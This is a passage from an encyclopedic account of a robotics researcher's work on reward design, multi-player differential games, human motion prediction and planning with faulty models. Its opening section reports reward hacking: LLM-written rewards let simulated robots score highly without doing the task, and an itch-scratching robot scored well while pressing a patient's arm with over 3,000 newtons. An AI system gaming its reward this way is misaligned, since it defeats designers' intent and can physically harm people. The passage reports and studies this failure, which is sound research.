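*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) covers how to choose the features, a step the 2018 studies left out. It starts from a description of the task and guides the user to the outcomes that matter. The user then compares behaviours, and each comparison rules out some of the possible weights.

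Language models can now do much of the tuning. In Eureka, a model writes several reward programs, a simulated robot trains on each, and the model revises the best one. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares six such methods, finds that most of the programs are weighted sums and that later rounds mainly adjust the weights. Ratner's participants did the same work with sliders, although the 2026 benchmark does not cite the 2018 paper. If a computer does the tuning, saving a designer's time matters less, but someone still has to make sure the reward is right.

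Rewards written by models often fail. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) reports that, across 20 tasks for robot hands, 21.2% of Eureka's rewards gave the robot no useful signal to learn from, and another 10.4% let it score highly without doing the task.

A robot can score well on a benchmark without behaving as intended. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, nine simulated humanoids scored at least 75% on the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, but both human raters judged all nine movements unnatural. The researchers also wrote simple programs that scored about as well by hopping backwards or rocking in place. In another test, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well while pressing on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. Writing a separate reward for each patient would have prevented this only if the designer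 could see the force and the reward had a feature for it.

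## Games, human motion and faulty models: work from 2019 onwards

The 2018 method assumes that a robot will move as planned, but a pedestrian may step in its way or a joint may jam. From 2019, Ratner worked mainly on planning for such situations, often with Dragan and Claire Tomlin, a control theorist at Berkeley.

### Drivers who react to each other

Robots often plan around people by predicting where each person will go and then finding a route that avoids them. Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues (2019) point out in *Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games* that this ignores how people respond to the robot. For example, a self-driving car trying to change lanes might predict that the driver alongside will hold a steady speed. It would then wait for a gap, even if that driver would have slowed down as soon as the car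 edged over. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because a car that predicts a pedestrian will get out of the way may keep going when the pedestrian doesn't.

Ratner is the second of the paper's five authors, after David Fridovich-Keil and before Lasse Peters, Dragan and Tomlin. They treat such encounters as differential games, in which several players continuously influence a shared state and each has a cost to minimise:

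Jᵢ = ∫ gᵢ(t, x(t), u₁(t), …, uₙ(t)) dt

Here x is the state, which includes everyone's position and speed, uᵢ is player i's action, such as steering or braking, and gᵢ is player i's cost at each moment. In the group's traffic example, gᵢ is a weighted sum of features such as distance from the lane centre and closeness to other players, so someone has to choose weights for every player, not only the robot.

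Ideally, the players' strategies would form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could lower its cost by changing only its own strategy. A strategy is a rule that gives a player's action for every time and state, so it includes the player's reactions to the others. Computing an equilibrium over all states is impractical for most traffic problems. The state of the group's intersection, with two cars and a pedestrian, takes 14 numbers to describe, too many for a computer to check every combination.

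Games are much easier to solve when the dynamics are linear and the costs are quadratic. The algorithm therefore solves a series of these simpler games, each an approximation of the real one:

1. Simulate everyone's current strategies from the starting state to get a trajectory.
2. Approximate the dynamics near that trajectory with linear equations.
3. Approximate each player's cost near the trajectory with a quadratic function.
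4. Solve the resulting game, which gives each player a new strategy.
5. Move part of the way from the old strategies towards the new ones.
6. Repeat until the trajectory stops changing.

The partial step is needed because the approximations hold only near the trajectory. After each round, player i's strategy is

uᵢ = ûᵢ − Pᵢ(x − x̂) − ηαᵢ

where x̂ and ûᵢ are the state and the player's action on the current trajectory. Pᵢ sets how the player reacts if the state departs from x̂, and αᵢ is the change to the planned action. Taking the full step, η = 1, often made the algorithm diverge, whereas a small fixed step such as 0.01 usually worked.

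In the simulated intersection, the algorithm first converged in under 0.25 seconds on a 2017 laptop, starting with no plan for any player. One car sped up to pass in front of the other, then slowed to let the pedestrian cross. The group also ran the algorithm on a TurtleBot 2, a small wheeled robot, as it crossed a room with two people. The robot solved the game again every quarter of a second, in under 50 milliseconds each time. When one person turned sharply, the robot changed its route to keep its distance.

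An earlier method, in which players take turns replanning, ran at two updates a second in a two-car race, although the problems differ too much for a strict comparison. Larger games would still be slow, because the work in each round can grow with the cube of the number of players multiplied by the cube of the size of the state. Doubling the number of cars doubles both, which could make each round take 64 times as long.

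The algorithm is not guaranteed to converge. A robot planning alone can shrink each change to its plan until the change is an improvement, but in a game a change that helps one player may hurt another. The group tested convergence by simulating three people trying to swap places in a narrow hallway while staying a metre apart. From 500 random starting strategies, the algorithm failed to converge 6 times, and another 5 times it reached unusual solutions in which people came within half a metre of each other.

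The other runs fell into three groups, depending on who made room for whom. This could cause trouble with real people, because the robot might settle on a solution in which the person gives way, when the person expects the robot to.

Even when the algorithm converges, it finds an equilibrium only of the last approximate game, which leaves out some of the ways players affect each other's costs. In *An Iterative Quadratic Method for General-Sum Differential Games with Feedback Linearizable Dynamics*, Fridovich-Keil, Rubies-Royo and Tomlin (2019) acknowledge that such methods may not find even a local equilibrium, in which no player gains from a small change of strategy. They also found that the original algorithm was sensitive to step size. Their version, developed without Ratner, works for cars, quadcopters and other machines whose nonlinear dynamics can be cancelled out by a controller. The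 linear equations then hold far from the current trajectory, so the algorithm can take larger steps, and it converged more often and faster than the original.

### People who walk somewhere unexpected

The game-playing robot also has to assume what other people want. In the TurtleBot test, it assumed that both people wanted to keep their distance. Two further papers deal with a robot whose model of a person is wrong. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) appeared in the ICRA proceedings in 2020. It lists Somil Bansal, Andrea Bajcsy and Ratner as equal contributors, with Dragan and Tomlin as the other authors. The same five people wrote the journal article *A Robust Control Framework for Human Motion Prediction* (Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues, 2021). Ratner is the third author of both papers.

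In the main example, a robot shares a room with a person and expects the person to walk to one of two goals. It allows for some wandering by modelling the person's heading as a normal distribution centred on the direction of the goal, with a standard deviation of 45 degrees. As the person moves, the robot updates its belief about which goal they are walking to. But the person is walking to a third place, midway between the two.

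A standard Bayesian predictor handles this badly. Suppose the two goals are far away, 45 degrees to the left and right. Under either goal, one step straight ahead is 61% as likely as one directly towards the goal. But ten steps straight ahead are only 0.7% as likely as ten towards the goal, because the predictor treats the deviations as independent, and independent deviations should partly cancel out. The robot therefore predicts that the person will veer left or right, and may plan a path straight through the middle.

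The most cautious alternative is to avoid every place the person could reach. At the researchers' assumed walking speed of about 0.6 metres per second, the person could reach anywhere within 1.8 metres in three seconds, and avoiding that whole circle can block most of a small room.

Ratner and the other researchers use the model of the person only to rule out very unlikely actions. The robot considers a heading u possible if

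p(u | x, goal 1) × b(goal 1) + p(u | x, goal 2) × b(goal 2) ≥ δ

where b is the robot's belief in each goal and δ is a threshold chosen by the designer. It treats every heading that passes as equally possible. In the example, with equal belief in both goals and δ = 0.02, walking straight ahead has a probability density of 0.31 and easily passes. Turning around has a density below 0.006 and does not. Because walking straight ahead favours neither goal, the belief stays even and every further step also passes, so the robot leaves room for the person's real path.

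The robot also has to predict how its own belief will change. If the person takes several steps to the left, a sudden move to the right becomes less likely, and the robot may be able to rule it out. A predictor that ignored these changes in belief would treat the person as choosing a new goal at every step. The researchers therefore include the belief in the state and use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to compute every combination of position and belief that the possible actions can produce. This method describes the set of reachable states with a function that is zero or negative inside the set, and solves a differential equation for how the function changes over time.

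The method needs a model that separates likely actions from unlikely ones, but the probabilities don't have to be accurate. If every action the real person is likely enough to take also passes the robot's threshold, the predicted set will contain every place those actions can lead. This guarantee does not cover actions to which the model assigns a very low probability, such as turning back for dropped keys. A lower threshold covers more of these actions but leaves the robot less room to move.

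Bajcsy's Berkeley dissertation, *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), includes a chapter based on the 2021 article. Bajcsy reports simulations in which people walked more or less directly to a known goal. The new method's predictions were accurate at all the levels of randomness tested and covered about 45% of the area the person could reach, roughly twice the area the Bayesian predictor covered. In further simulations, people headed for unexpected goals or walked around obstacles that the robot did not know about. As their behaviour looked stranger, the Bayesian predictor lost more accuracy than the new method did.

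These were small tests, with seven starting positions for each level of randomness, seven unexpected goals and seven obstacles. The researchers also tried the midway case with a TurtleBot and a real pedestrian. The robot collided with the person when it used the Bayesian predictor, and had to leave the test area when it used the most cautious predictor. With the new method, it changed course early and reached its goal without a collision.

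The computation grows exponentially with the number of possible goals, since each adds a dimension to the state, but only linearly with how far ahead the robot predicts. The linear growth is an advantage if people may change their minds, because a Bayesian predictor then has to consider every sequence of goals, or 2,048 sequences for two goals over 11 time steps. In Bajcsy's comparison, the Bayesian predictor became too slow for predictions more than 1.8 seconds ahead.

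Bansal and colleagues also used reachability to calculate how long a robot must watch someone before it can trust its model. In their example, the robot starts out 90% sure that a person is moving at random, when the person is actually walking nearly straight. It takes between 3.2 and 11.2 seconds to become 90% sure of the truth. It takes longest when the person keeps walking 15 degrees off course, which is about the largest deviation still likely under the model. A robot could guard against both possibilities for 11.2 seconds, then plan more efficiently. In later work without Ratner, Bajcsy applied the same idea to a self-driving car at an intersection with a human driver who might go straight or turn left.

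### Robots that do not move as planned

A robot's model of its own movements can be wrong too. Ratner's doctoral dissertation, *Robot Planning and Execution with Unreliable Models* (2022), gives the example of a robot arm reaching for a goal when someone grabs it and stops one joint from moving. The arm can no longer follow its planned path, and a planner that still assumes the joint works may choose another path that fails for the same reason.

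One solution is to switch to a better model. If each of the arm's seven joints could be free or locked, there are 128 possible models, and checking them all continuously is wasteful when the joints nearly always work. Ratner's estimator keeps a small set of models, adds others when the current ones do not fit the sensor readings, and later drops those it no longer needs. Ratner tested this on a real Jaco arm with one joint held still, and on a simulated NASA arm for a lander on Jupiter's moon Europa, with one joint's actuator temporarily degraded by 75%. The simulations compared the estimator with a standard one, the interacting multiple model estimator, and included cases where the sensors were noisier than expected.

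Sometimes none of the available models is right. *Planning and Execution using Inaccurate Models with Provable Guarantees* (Vemula, Oza and colleagues, 2020), co-written by Likhachev, had introduced a method called CMAX for such cases. When an action's result differs from the model's prediction, CMAX leaves the model unchanged and penalises that action in that state. This pushes the planner towards a detour, as the vase penalty did for the robot with the cup.

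CMAX is guaranteed to complete the task under certain assumptions about the model. Vemula and colleagues tested it on a PR2 robot that had been given the wrong mass for an object it was moving, and on a seven-jointed arm with one joint not working.

Ratner, Tomlin and Likhachev developed the idea further in *Operating with Inaccurate Models by Integrating Control-Level Discrepancy Information into Planning*, presented at ICRA in 2023. The approach uses information from the robot's controller, the program that issues motor commands to keep the robot on its planned path. If the robot drifts off the path, the system estimates the size of the error and stores it in a discrepancy model. The planner then adds a penalty to actions likely to cause similar errors. Ratner also describes the approach in the dissertation.

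This can provide more detail than checking only whether each planned action ended in the right place. Suppose the controller measures the robot's position 50 times during a one-second planned action. If a fan blows the robot off course, those measurements can show where the push began and how strong it was, whereas the final position shows only that the robot missed its target.

The dissertation describes simulations in which a wire blocked the robot's path, a fan pushed it into an obstacle, or three fans and a wire stood in its way. Ratner measured how long the robot took to finish, how far it travelled, how long it spent planning and how often it replanned. Ratner also ran a test with an unseen wire on Astrobee, a free-flying robot. According to Alexandrov in *Astrobee*, NASA sent Astrobees to the International Space Station in 2019, and they have since supported almost two dozen research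 projects there.

With added penalties, the robot can learn to avoid a problem without knowing whether a fan or a wire caused it. But it has to encounter the problem first, which may be unacceptable if the first collision could hurt someone. It also needs another route.

### Doctorate and later career

Ratner completed a PhD in electrical engineering and computer sciences at Berkeley in 2022, with a dissertation dated that fall. Ratner names Dragan and Tomlin as committee co-chairs and thanks both as advisers. The other members were Ken Goldberg, a Berkeley professor, and Terry Fong, whom Ratner credits with introducing several research problems at NASA. A NASA Space Technology Research Fellowship supported the work, and Ratner thanks the Intelligent Robotics Group at NASA's Ames Research Center for the chance to work on space robotics.

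*Robot Planning and Execution with Unreliable Models* presents three algorithms: the estimator that switches models, the method that uses the controller's errors, and the method for predicting human motion. Ratner treats the last two as versions of the same idea of relying on a model only where it is likely to be accurate. The final part of the dissertation outlines how all three might work together in one system. The dissertation has no chapter on the 2018 reward design method or the work on differential games.

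In the acknowledgements, Ratner also thanked "Max", almost certainly Maxim Likhachev, for an introduction to robotics research. Ratner looked forward to continuing their work together, and their ICRA paper appeared the following year. The sources found do not confirm what position Ratner has held since the doctorate.
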